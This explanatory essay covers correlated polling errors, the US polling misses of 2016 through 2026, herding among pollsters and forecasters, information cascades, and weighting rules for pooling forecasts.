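The last column allows a rough estimate of the correlation between polls' errors. If shared errors follow a bell curve, the Senate average of 2.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6. The square of 2.6 is about half the squared error of a Senate poll, so the correlation is about 0.5. It is about the same for governors' races and closer to a third for presidential ones. By the formula for the effective number, averaging any number of Senate polls is at most about as accurate as averaging two polls with unrelated errors. For presidential polls in a state, the limit is about three.

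Polling averages miss by more than they would if individual polls were just noisier than their margins of error suggest. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated polls with twice the usual sampling variance but no shared error. The averages of these polls landed much closer to the results than the averages of real polls did, particularly in races for senator and governor. Voters changing their minds late doesn't explain the errors either, because polls taken a month before an election were about as accurate as polls taken a week before.

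Across all the races, the shared errors centred near zero, so always adding a few points to one party would not have removed them. Their average size showed no clear trend between 2000 and 2012, even though survey response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012. A later study of 6,375 polls of Senate races from 1990 to 2022 found a trend toward smaller but more uniform errors, according to one of its researchers in the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog.

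Gelman, who worked on the 2018 paper, agrees in the same discussion that "twice the stated margin" is not a general rule. A poll of 3,200 people has half the stated margin of a poll of 800 but may well have the same trouble reaching Republicans.

### A lead in three states

The figures above are errors in one candidate's share of the two-party vote. The rest of this section uses errors in the lead, which are twice as large because the other candidate loses whatever one gains.

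Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points in each of three states and will lose the election only if they lose all three. The polling average in each state has an error centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. That size is realistic, since doubling the shared errors in the table gives a standard deviation of about 3 points in presidential races and 5 in Senate races. The candidate loses a state if its polling average overstates their lead by more than 3 points, which has a 22.7% chance.

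If the three errors are independent, the chance of losing all three states is 0.227 × 0.227 × 0.227, or about 1.2%. If they are identical, losing one state means losing them all, so the chance is still about 23%.

| Correlation between the states' errors | Chance of losing all three | Chance of winning the election |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 23% | 77% |

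The polls are the same in every row. A forecaster who treats the states as independent is almost certain of a win, while a more careful forecaster would give it odds of about 3 to 1.

Correlated errors can help the leader as well as hurt. If the candidate needed all three states to win, the chance of winning would be 46% with independent errors but 77% with identical ones. As the errors become more correlated, the chance of winning the election gets closer to the chance of winning a single state.

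In 2016, published forecasts of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the presidency ranged from 71% (the website FiveThirtyEight) to more than 99%, with the New York Times at 85% the day before the vote. These forecasters all used much the same state polls. In the example, changing only the correlation between state errors produces nearly the same range. Forecasters can also become too sure by assuming that errors are small. If every state has the same error, but its standard deviation is 2 points instead of 4, the candidate in the example wins 93% of the time. Correlation may therefore not explain the whole disagreement, but a forecast above 99% is very hard to justify without assuming either that polling errors are independent across states or that they are tiny.

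The 2016 polls shared a modest error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated that Donald Trump beat the forecasts by about 2 points, and he carried nearly all the key swing states. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, noted in its review that polls in eight states showed a lead of three points or less. The final RealClearPolitics averages put Clinton ahead by 272 to 266 in the Electoral College, which decides the presidency state by state, so Trump was one state away from winning.

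Trump's victory was at least 29 times as likely under the forecast that gave Clinton a 71% chance as under those that gave her more than 99%. That is fairly strong evidence against near-certainty, but not evidence that 71% was right, since a 50% forecast would have scored better still.

### The misses of 2016, 2020 and 2024

AAPOR has reviewed the polls after each recent presidential election. AAPOR (2025) measures the error in the last three the same way, using polls from the final two weeks. The figures are the average number of points by which the polls overstated the Democratic lead.

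| Election | National presidential polls | State presidential polls | Polls of all races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 2020 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

National polls in 2016 were quite accurate. They showed Clinton ahead by about 3 points, and she won the popular vote by 2, as AAPOR noted when it published its review of that year's polls. The larger errors were in state polls. AAPOR found most support for two explanations: a real late swing to Trump, and the failure of many pollsters to weight by education, which left their samples with too many graduates. The swing affected any poll that had finished interviewing before it happened, while the missing weights were a mistake in method that many pollsters shared. Many pollsters then began weighting by education, but in 2020 they overstated Democrats by more than in 2016.

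Polls did better in 2024, when state polls had their smallest average miss for a presidential election since 1944. Most pollsters had assumed that the electorate would be distributed much as it was in 2020. But turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Joe Biden, which AAPOR thinks explains a moderate share of the remaining error. Polls also overstated Democratic support among Hispanic voters and underestimated how many people who had not voted in 2020 would vote in 2024.

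The 2024 polls were more accurate, but pooling them helped little. The 60 national polls from the final two weeks missed by 2.6 points on average, and their mean missed by 2.5, so pooling polls from 36 firms reduced the average error by only 0.1 points. In 2016, when errors fell on both sides of the result, the national polls missed by 2.1 points on average, but their mean missed by only 1.0.

The typical spread of presidential polls within a battleground state also fell, from 3.5 points in 2016 to 2.3 in 2024. AAPOR thinks that wider use of political variables in sampling and weighting probably narrowed the spread. It found no evidence that pollsters had copied each other, which some observers had suspected.

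Three misses in a row toward the same party are rare in presidential polling. Recent midterm polls did not miss consistently toward one party. AAPOR found an average error of 0.1 points toward Democrats in 2018 and 0.6 points toward Republicans in 2022.

### November 2026

Polls understated Democrats in the 2026 midterms, although many people had expected the polls to overstate them again. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes the journalist Marc Novicoff's description of Democratic voters who saw good numbers and "braced for disappointment".

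G. Elliott Morris, who runs a polling newsletter and conducts his own polls, calculates in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) that the average Democratic candidate did 3.5 points better than the polls had shown. Since 1998 polling averages have typically been off by about 2.8 points, sometimes toward one party and sometimes toward the other. He ranks 2026 as the fourth-largest miss in his data, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. The average miss was about the same in Senate, House and governors' races. In the national House vote, polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and Morris expected a final lead of about 14.

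The largest errors came in closely watched races. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared the final averages with the count on the day after the vote:

| Senate race | Final polling average | Result at that point | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Democrat by 2.6 | Democrat by 12.1 | 9.5 |
| Georgia | Democrat by 8.6 | Democrat by 18.0 | 9.4 |
| North Carolina | Democrat by 11.0 | Democrat by 19.6 | 8.6 |
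| South Carolina | Republican by 2.6 | Democrat by 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Iowa | Tied | Democrat by 4.1 | 4.1 |

Polls missed in the same direction in 18 of 22 Senate races. This is better evidence of a shared error than a list of the worst misses, which will look bad in any year. If misses in different states were unrelated and equally likely to favour either party, at least 18 would be in the same direction in only about one election in 230.

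Newsweek's *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final polls of five national pollsters in six close Senate races. Their average misses ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, though with so few races, some of the difference between firms is luck. AtlasIntel overstated Democrats in four of the six states, but every miss above 5 points, from any firm, understated the Democrat. In Texas, where the Democrat won by about 12 points, the New York Times and Siena had him ahead by 7.1, AtlasIntel by 5.9 and YouGov by 4. YouGov's poll of 2,141 likely voters there missed by 8 points, although its stated margin allowed for an error of only roughly 6 points in the lead.

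The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, published a first review within days. According to *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), the original version found that Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 of 27 races for senator or governor, and by about 4 points on average. One exception was Pennsylvania's race for governor, where polls overstated the Democrat by less than 3 points. Keeter (2026) updated the review in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* when counting was nearly complete, and concluded that polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democratic advantage. Pew thought it too early to say why.

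### Who voted or who answered

Morris blames the likely-voter models. He says that pollsters reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote, and that the models that relied most on past voting were the least accurate.

For example, suppose a tenth of the voters in an election skipped the previous one, and they favour Democrats by 46 points (the figure Morris gives for 2026 voters who skipped 2024). If Democrats win by 14 overall, they must lead by a little over 10 among everyone else. A likely-voter model that counts these voters as a twentieth of the electorate will then put the Democratic lead at about 12. Any firm whose model relies on voting history will make a similar error, however carefully it drew its sample.

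The rival explanation is that Democrats, or people switching to them, were less likely to answer polls than others of the same age, education and politics. Many people blame the reverse problem for the polling errors of 2016 and 2020.

The two explanations imply different things about the sample before the pollster picks out likely voters. If the wrong people answered, that sample should look too Republican. Morris tested this on his own polls, in which he weights all adults so that their reported 2024 vote matches the real result, a Trump win by 1.5 points. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had backed Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, compared with about 5 in a large survey of actual voters. They favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, compared with an expected result of 14.

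Morris also checked whether the final poll had missed people who switched sides, and found that it had not. In that poll, 9% of Trump voters who were sure to vote backed Democrats, compared with 7% in the survey of actual voters. Harris voters backed Democrats 97% to 2% in both.

This is good evidence that one pollster's sample was sound. It is weaker evidence about other pollsters, who reach people in different ways, and Morris has an interest in showing that the raw data were fine. The benchmark is itself a survey. People also tend to exaggerate how likely they are to vote, so a sample with slightly too many Republicans could produce the right answer by accident if its Democrats overstated their chances of voting.

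Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were more willing than Republicans to take pre-election surveys in 2026. This counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which Democrats in general were hard to reach. It is weak evidence about switchers, who may have been unusually unwilling to respond. Pollsters also had difficulty interpreting a surplus of Democrats in a sample, because Democrats could have been keener to answer surveys or keener to vote. Weighting the surplus away is right only in the first case.

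### Did corrections for earlier misses contribute?

Weighting by party or past vote became common after pollsters had understated Trump's support. Keeter and Kennedy report in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (2026) that almost 70% of national polls did one or the other in 2024, and they think the practice has made polls modestly more accurate. Pew had argued against it for years, but in *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations* (2026), the same researchers say that falling response rates and a growing gap between the parties in who responds have strengthened the case for it.

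Weighting by past vote can introduce error because some people misreport how they voted. Suppose a poll reaches exactly the right mix of 1,000 people who voted in 2024, 500 for each candidate, but ten of the Trump voters have soured on him and now say they didn't vote. The pollster sees 490 Trump voters instead of 500 and gives each of them a little more weight to make up the difference. But the missing ten are still in the sample, labelled as non-voters, so Trump's remaining supporters count for about ten people too many and the Democratic lead comes out about a point too low.

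Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting of State Navigate, a group that studies state elections, had warned of this before the vote. In *Total Recall Bias*, they estimated that it would lower the Democratic lead in a typical national poll by 1 to 2 points. They cited studies from several countries in which people's memory of their vote drifted toward their current preference. They also noted that in the average poll of the 2025 Virginia governor's race, respondents' reported 2024 vote matched the state's 2024 result, although the people who turned out had favoured Harris by a much larger margin. Draeger (2025) reported in *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* that polls understated Democrats in that race and in New Jersey.

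Raw Story's *Pollster flags Trump voter phenomenon that may be causing polls to underestimate Dems* (2026) reports that Morris made the same point in October 2026. The two warnings were not independent, because Morris sits on State Navigate's polling committee and the group used data from Morris's polls.

Their figures suggest that the final polls contained too many Trump voters. In polls since September that published respondents' reported 2024 vote, that vote was on average 2.2 points more Democratic than the true result, which amounts to a Harris lead of about 1 point nationally. Morris puts Harris's lead among the real electorate at about 5 points. Since nearly all Harris voters and very few Trump voters backed Democrats, this difference would lower the Democratic lead in the polls by almost 4 points, which is most of the national miss. The calculation is rough because only about half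 of polls published the figure, and some of them included people who weren't likely to vote. It also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the likely-voter models, which together determine the final mix of voters.

Morris's own test is some evidence against a large effect from misreported votes. The polls in that test were weighted by recalled 2024 vote, and the respondents who were sure to vote were not too Republican. It seems plausible that misreporting shifts the industry's average by about a point, but nobody has established this.

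A lesson from 2024 may also have misled pollsters about turnout. AAPOR found that firms that used voting records to identify likely voters did better that year than firms that relied on what people said. If Morris is right, people's own statements were the better guide in 2026. The underlying error in both years was expecting an electorate too much like an earlier one, which led pollsters to miss new Republican voters in 2024 and, on Morris's account, Democratic ones in 2026.

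Given the warnings from Morris and State Navigate, the 2026 miss was probably not a complete surprise. But in October, a forecaster choosing a correction had no consistent pattern to follow. Polls had understated Republicans in three presidential elections, shown almost no lean in two midterms, and understated Democrats in one set of state elections in 2025. Shifting the 2026 polls toward Republicans by 2.7 points, the size of the 2024 miss, would have increased the average understatement of Democrats from 3.5 points to 6.2.

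## Herding: when forecasters move toward one another

Swing-state polls in 2024 were so similar that some observers suspected pollsters of adjusting their results to match everyone else's. That would be herding, which means moving toward other forecasts just because other people made them. Herding is hard to spot from outside because agreement looks the same whether forecasters copied each other, read the same reports or used the same methods.

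In Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), the finance professor Narasimhan Jegadeesh distinguishes herding from responding to the same news. When a company reports good earnings, many analysts raise their forecasts at about the same time because they have all read the announcement. Analysts herd when they imitate others because it pays. Jegadeesh cites earlier research in which weaker analysts often mimicked better ones in the hope of earning more.

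Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, treat analysts as herding if they publish a number closer to the consensus (the average of the forecasts already out) than their own best estimate. That estimate already reflects everything they know, including the consensus, so learning from other people's forecasts isn't herding if those people probably know something you don't. But a panel can go badly wrong even when everyone learns from the others sensibly and reports honestly.

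### How honest copying can lock in a mistake

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee published a model of herding, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another. In both models, people see what others chose but not why, and it can be rational for them to copy those choices even when their own information points the other way. Economists call the result an information cascade.

Suppose people in a long line must each answer a yes-or-no question, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Each person hears all the earlier answers and has one private clue that is right two times in three.

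1. The first person follows their own clue.
2. The second person gives the same answer if their clue agrees with it. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out, and we can assume that the second person follows their own.
3. If the first two both say yes, the third person knows that there were two clues for yes. A single clue for no is outnumbered, so the third person says yes whatever their own clue was.
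4. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third, and is in the same position as the third was. So is everyone after that.

If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel and the third person starts afresh. The chance that a pair are both right is 4/9, the chance that both are wrong is 1/9, and otherwise the next pair begins again. So among the pairs that settle the matter, one in five settles it wrongly, and everyone who follows copies the mistake. (If people whose clue conflicts with the previous answer toss a coin instead, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to two in seven.)

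A majority vote based on a hundred clues would be wrong about three times in 10,000. A hundred people answering in turn are wrong 20% of the time, because on average fewer than four of them use their own clue before the copying starts. A majority vote of five people who hadn't heard each other would be wrong about as often, 21% of the time. Someone who hears 98 people in a row say yes should be only 80% sure that the answer is yes.

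The trouble comes from asking for yes or no answers. If people gave probabilities, the third person in the line would say 89% with a clue for yes and 67% with a clue for no, so the fourth could work out what the clue had been. The last person could work out every earlier clue in the same way, so the last forecast would be the best pooled forecast. Averaging all the forecasts would be worse, because it would count the earliest clues again in every later forecast.

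Moving toward earlier forecasts works only if people allow for how much those forecasts have in common. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* cites a theoretical result by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin that people who imitate too much have some chance of converging on wrong beliefs in the long run.

### Hiding in the crowd and standing out from it

In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein gave a different reason for copying, which is that forecasters care about their reputations. They assumed that good forecasters tend to see the same things and so make the same mistakes, while bad ones make mistakes of their own.

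Here is a version with numbers. An employer has two forecasters and thinks each has a 50% chance of being good. All good forecasters receive the same clue, which is right two times in three. Bad forecasters are guessing at random. After the outcome is known, the employer should revise the chance that the first forecaster is good as follows:

| What happened | Chance that the first forecaster is good |
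|---|---|
| Both were right | 63% |
| Both were wrong | 55% |
| Only the first was right | 44% |
| Only the first was wrong | 22% |

It is better for your reputation to be wrong in company than right alone. Two good forecasters would never disagree, so a disagreement proves that at least one of the two is bad. Someone who speaks second therefore has a reason to repeat the first forecast even when their own clue says otherwise. (The table assumes that the employer takes both forecasts at face value. An employer who expected copying would learn less from agreement.)

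The result depends on good forecasters sharing their errors. If their clues were independent, being right alone would raise the first forecaster's chance of being good to 57%, and being wrong together would lower it to 40%. The incentive to herd should then disappear.

Other forecasters gain by standing out. Suppose the winners of a contest split one prize. Ten people have already forecast growth of 2%, which has a 50% chance of being right, and nobody has chosen 3%, which has a 10% chance. An eleventh person can expect to collect 4.5% of the prize by forecasting 2%, or 10% by forecasting 3%.

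Theorists disagree about which forecasters should herd and which should exaggerate. Naujoks and colleagues describe a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which junior managers exaggerate their private information to look talented, then become cautious once they have a reputation to protect. They also cite a study by Harrison Hong and co-authors that found the reverse among stock analysts. Less experienced analysts herded more and were punished more for bold or poor forecasts.

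Herding and exaggeration both make a single forecast worse for its reader, but they affect an average differently. Ten people again estimate the length of a field. They all know the surveyor's figure, and each also has one measurement of their own. An honest estimate weights the two equally. People who herd toward the surveyor's figure give their own measurement less weight, and people who want to stand out give it more.

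| Weight on own measurement | Squared error of one report | Squared error of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (herding) | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 50% (honest) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 75% (exaggerating) | 0.63 | 0.12 |

Herding and exaggerating make individual reports less accurate by the same amount, but herding doubles the squared error of the average, while exaggerating cuts it by more than half. The average of honest reports gives too little weight to private evidence, and exaggerating happens to correct for this. Extremizing the average makes the same kind of correction, so a pooler who extremizes exaggerated reports may overcorrect.

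### What financial analysts and currency forecasters do

Similar forecasts aren't evidence of herding, so researchers need a test that doesn't depend on similarity. Most use the one in *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006). It relies on the fact that an honest best estimate is equally likely to turn out too high or too low, whatever the forecaster knew when making it. That should hold whether the forecast is above or below the consensus.

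Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is €2.00 a share, and an analyst privately expects €2.40 but publishes €2.20. If earnings have an even chance of exceeding €2.40, they have a better than even chance of exceeding €2.20. Herders' above-consensus forecasts will therefore be too high less than half the time. One test for herding averages the share of above-consensus forecasts that were too high and the share of below-consensus forecasts that were too low. This average is 50% for honest forecasters, lower for herders and higher for forecasters who exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

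Averaging the two shares removes the effect of shared surprises. If a recession hits after the forecasts are made, perhaps 80% of the above-consensus forecasts will be too high and only 20% of the below-consensus ones too low, but the average is still 50%. Shared evidence doesn't distort the test either, because it makes honest forecasts similar without making them more likely to miss on one side.

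Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus, in the direction of their private information, rather than herding. Naujoks and colleagues applied the same test to German analysts' forecasts from 1994 to 2005 and found that about 60% missed actual earnings on the side away from the consensus. If forecasters' uncertainty follows a bell curve, pushing each forecast about a quarter of a standard deviation too far from the consensus would produce that share. German analysts exaggerated more when more of them followed the same company. They exaggerated even for the technology companies of the Neuer Markt during the dot-com bubble, when popular opinion held that analysts were following each other.

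The test can't show whether analysts exaggerate on purpose, because someone who sincerely trusts their own research too much will produce the same pattern. Bordalo and colleagues found this sort of overreaction among economists, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate deliberately in a survey. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, offer some evidence that incentives matter. Analysts gave their private information too much weight on average, and more so when their forecast was more favourable than the consensus, whereas overconfidence alone should affect favourable and unfavourable forecasts equally.

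Not everyone agrees that analysts have a motive to stand apart. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* found strong evidence of an incentive to herd. It used mergers between brokerages, which change the number of analysts following a company for reasons that have little to do with the company. In the study's theory, adding forecasters brings forecasts closer together if forecasters want to be close to each other, and spreads them out if they want to be different. Both findings could be right if overconfidence pushes analysts away from the consensus more strongly than the incentive to herd pulls them toward it. But that wouldn't explain why German analysts exaggerated more when more analysts followed the same company.

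The amount of herding found in currency forecasts depends heavily on the test. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts for nine currencies between 1995 and 2024, usually with 40 to 50 forecasters for each. They first tested whether forecasters above the consensus later revised down and those below it revised up. They found herding in 86% of cases, but their consensus included forecasts made at the same time, which nobody could yet have seen. With an older consensus, the figure fell to 44%.

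Even 44% may overstate herding, because noise in a forecast produces the same pattern. A forecast that is too high this month partly by chance will probably be less high next month, so the forecaster will seem to have moved toward the group without having looked at it. When Allayioti and Garratt used forecast errors instead of revisions, they found herding in about 18% of cases, its opposite, exaggeration, in about 31%, and neither in 51%. They conclude that currency forecasters differ mainly because they have different views and make different errors. Measures of uncertainty made little difference, although in theory people copy more when they're unsure.

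Forecasters of car sales also scatter away from the consensus, and according to *Forecasting US car sales and car registrations in Japan*, those who herd are more accurate. That isn't surprising, since the consensus is usually more accurate than a typical forecaster. Moving toward the average can therefore improve each person's forecast while making the average itself less accurate.

### What happens when people see each other's estimates

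In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions with numerical answers, and let them revise their estimates several times. In some groups the students saw no one else's answers, in some they saw the average, and in others they saw every estimate. When students saw others' answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but their collective estimate became no more accurate.

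Simon Farrell replied the same year that individuals in the experiment had become more accurate. By the identity for the mean, if the variance of the estimates falls and the squared error of their mean doesn't change, the members' average squared error falls by as much as the variance does.

For example, suppose the true value is 100 and three forecasters estimate 90, 130 and 170. Each sees the mean of 130 and moves halfway toward it, giving 110, 130 and 150. The mean is still 130, and the forecasters' average squared error has fallen from about 1,970 to about 1,170. But the original estimates fell on both sides of the true value, and the new ones are all above it. Anyone who judges uncertainty by the spread will now be more confident, even though the forecasters have no better information.

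Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola showed in 2017 that the mean itself can improve. In their experiment, people who started out closer to the truth tended to revise less. If the person who said 90 doesn't move and the others move halfway to the mean, the estimates become 90, 130 and 150, and the mean drops from 130 to about 123. The mean improved reliably in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts. Where one person was at the centre, the group moved toward that person's estimate, which could make the mean more or less accurate.

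*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a similar experiment with real forecasts of company earnings, in which the researchers randomly restricted what forecasters could see. Forecasters who saw others' forecasts were individually more accurate, but the consensus was more accurate when forecasters hadn't seen them. The table for the ten people measuring a field shows the same pattern.

In the August 2026 working paper *Combining Combined Forecasts*, Fernandes isolates the effect of who talks to whom by considering experts who are equally accurate and whose errors are equally correlated across every pair. Each expert averages their own forecast with those of their contacts and reports the result. A decision maker who knows nothing about these conversations then averages the reports.

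If everyone has the same number of contacts, whether two or fifty, every original forecast ends up with the same weight, so the final average is exactly as accurate as if nobody had talked. If everyone talks only to one central expert, that person's forecast enters every report and, with a hundred experts, gets almost half the total weight.

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.2, the average of a hundred experts who haven't talked is as accurate as the average of 4.8 independent forecasters. If they have all talked to the same colleague, the equivalent number falls to 2.5. At a correlation of 0.8, talking to the colleague raises the average's squared error by only about 6%. When everyone talks to the same colleague, the average is most accurate with 15 experts and gets slightly worse if more join, since each newcomer also brings in the colleague's opinion again.

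Discussion never improves the average in this model, because the experts exchange only numbers and a plain average is already the best way to combine them. In real discussions people can also share evidence, as they probably did in the super-forecasters' teams. The effect of discussion therefore depends on whether people explain their reasons, and whether one person's view reaches everyone before they have formed their own.

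### Were the 2024 swing-state polls too close together?

Just before the 2024 election, Nate Silver, who publishes the Silver Bulletin election forecast, accused pollsters of herding. According to a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked*, he examined 249 polls of the seven swing states with at least some interviews in October. In 193 of them (78%), the candidates were within 2.5 points of each other.

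According to Hot Air (2024), Silver used each poll's sample size to calculate the chance that it would show so close a race. If a state is exactly tied, that chance is about 38% for a random sample of 400 people and 54% for 863 people, the average sample that year. At these rates, around 135 polls should have been close. The Daily Wire's *Nate Silver Explains Why He Is Skeptical Of Battleground State Polling* (2024) quotes him putting the odds of at least 193 at 1 in 9.5 trillion. Assuming a tie favors the pollsters, because close results are rarer if one candidate is really ahead. Wisconsin was the most extreme state, with 92% of polls inside the band. *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024) gives Silver's odds for that state as 1 in 2.8 million.

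NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024), an analysis by the political scientist Josh Clinton, found the same bunching in 321 swing-state polls. Exact ties made up 21% of them, compared with the 11% expected from random samples of a tied race. Only nine polls showed a lead of more than 5 points, when chance alone should have produced about 32.

The calculations are sound, but swing-state polls aren't simple random samples. Prospect's *US election pollsters weren’t as far off as people think* (2024) imagines an election in Narnia, where everyone in the north votes for the Lion and everyone in the south for the Witch. A random sample would miss by a few points because it would include slightly too many northerners or southerners. A pollster who included the right proportion of each would get the result exactly right every time.

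American voters are fairly predictable. Sam Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, simulated an electorate with 45% Democratic leaners, 45% Republican leaners and 10% independents. Leaners vote for their own side 90% of the time, and independents split evenly. Most of the chance error in a random sample of these voters comes from how many leaners of each kind it happens to include. Weighting each group to its known size removes this part of the error, leaving only the chance variation in how people within each group vote.

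For polls of 863 people in a tied race, this makes a large difference:

| Method | Typical chance error in the lead | Polls within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no weighting | 3.4 points | 54% |
| Weighted by party, 90% of leaners loyal | 2.2 points | 74% |
| Weighted by past vote, 95% of past voters loyal | 1.8 points | 84% |

Silver's 78% falls between the last two rows. With Wang's voters, honest pollsters would produce at least 193 close polls out of 249 about one time in eight. The figure of 1 in 9.5 trillion therefore applies to random samples, and it provides very little evidence about whether pollsters who weight their polls were herding.

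This doesn't rule out herding, because the table is idealised. Real firms choose different weights and likely-voter models, which should spread their results out. Josh Clinton (2024), in *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters’ decisions*, showed that simple, defensible weighting choices could move the Harris–Trump margin in a single poll by 8 points. This freedom also makes herding easy. A pollster who gets a strange result can look for something wrong with it, change the weights and stop looking once the result seems normal, without meaning to copy anyone.

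The accuracy of the polling average depends on which explanation is right. Weighting by a good target removes noise and makes each poll more accurate, whereas copying only hides the noise. If ten pollsters publish in turn, and each one after the first reports the midpoint between their own result and the average of the polls already out, their figures will be close together. But the first poll will have 35% of the weight in the final average, which will be only as accurate as about six independent polls.

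### Telling copying from weighting

If pollsters copy one another, their results should be closer to polls released before theirs than to polls released after. AAPOR compared each 2024 poll with the average of other polls from the week before its release and with the average from the week after. The two distances were about the same, and only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier ones.

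This evidence is weaker than it looks. The averages hardly moved in 2024, even after an assassination attempt and a change of candidate, so a firm that copied the average would have been as close to the next week's average as to the previous week's. The test could detect pollsters who followed a changing average, but not those who had decided that the race must be tied.

AAPOR's second test is better. Its task force applied its own standard weights to the raw answers from 59 samples, without reference to other polls' results. The errors had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points before weighting and between 4 and 5 points after, roughly what the firms' own weights had achieved. So ordinary weighting was enough to produce the agreement in those samples. CHIP50's *A few more thoughts on weighting* (2024) reports the same effect in its own survey data. With demographic weights alone, eight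 of CHIP50's estimates differed from the FiveThirtyEight polling averages by more than 5 points. None did after CHIP50 added simple weights for past vote.

The firms that gave AAPOR their raw data did so voluntarily, though, and a firm that had manipulated its results would have been less likely to volunteer. AAPOR could also study only published polls, and a pollster can herd by not publishing an odd result. *PollWatch 2024* compares this to measuring men's average height after discarding everyone below 5 feet 4. No analysis of published polls, or of the raw data behind them, would reveal this kind of herding.

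Firms that agreed closely on the overall margin disagreed by 15 to 20 points about groups such as young adults and independents. Either copying or weighting by past vote could produce this pattern, because a copier would adjust only the headline figure, and weighting by past vote constrains the total while leaving the groups free to vary. The timing is slight evidence against copying. Pollsters have the most reason to copy at the end of a campaign, when their final poll decides how people judge them, but AAPOR found that the spread had narrowed by a similar amount over the whole 2024 cycle.

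Ann Selzer's final Iowa poll, the best-known outlier of 2024, shows why a pollster might be tempted to copy others. Selzer, who didn't adjust her samples for education or political affiliation, had Harris 3 points ahead, and Trump won the state by 13. Copying other polls would have saved her from a 16-point miss, but it would also have made her poll useless to anyone averaging it with the rest.

The evidence suggests that weighting explains most of the bunching in 2024, and that some firms may also have herded. To settle this, pollsters would have to register each poll and its weighting method before interviewing anyone, then publish the result and the raw data whatever they showed. Anyone could then see whether a pollster had withheld a poll or changed its weights after the answers came in.

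## Pooling rules that correct for what forecasters share

A pooler who suspects that a panel shares evidence or errors can use alternatives to the simple average. Some pooling rules use forecasters' past errors to set each one's weight. Others need no past record, but ask each forecaster to also predict the average forecast of the rest of the panel.

### Weights based on past errors

Weights calculated from a panel's past errors often do worse than the simple average. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this pattern the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

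Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in the estimated weights. Claeskens and colleagues derived how much those errors increase the variance of the pooled forecast's error. In the simplest case, with two forecasters and weight errors unrelated to the forecasts, the increase is the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts.

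Suppose two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 1.5 and an error covariance of 0.5. The best weights are two thirds and one third, which give an error variance of 0.833. The simple average gives 0.875, so even the best weights would cut the squared error by less than 5%. The difference between the two forecasters' errors has a variance of 1.5. The simple average's weight on the better forecaster is 1/6 too low, which adds (1/6)² × 1.5, or 0.042, to the error variance. An estimated weight beats the simple average only if its typical error is smaller than 1/6.

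If errors follow a bell curve and neither forecaster's accuracy changes, the estimated weights perform like this:

| Past questions | Typical error of the estimated weight | Error variance of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 22 | 0.17 | 0.875 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.855 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.842 |

After five questions, the combined forecast is worse than the better forecaster alone. It takes 22 questions, or five and a half years of quarterly forecasts, to match the simple average. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters stay for 15 quarters on average, so many leave before their records are long enough to use, and new members have no record.

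Larger panels need longer track records to estimate the weights well. A panel of ten forecasters requires estimates of ten variances and 45 covariances, and with 40 past questions the estimated weights give an error variance 30% above that of the best weights. Claeskens and colleagues add that estimating weights from the same data as the forecasts can bias the combined forecast even if no individual forecaster is biased. The combined forecast is then not guaranteed to beat even the individual forecasts.

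Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the covariances and weighting each forecaster by the inverse of their average squared error. In the example, this gives weights of 60% and 40% and an error variance of 0.84, which is almost the best possible. The shortcut loses more accuracy when forecasters differ widely in accuracy and their errors are highly correlated. With variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, its error variance is 1.31, which is better than the simple average's 2.05 but worse than the first forecaster's 1.

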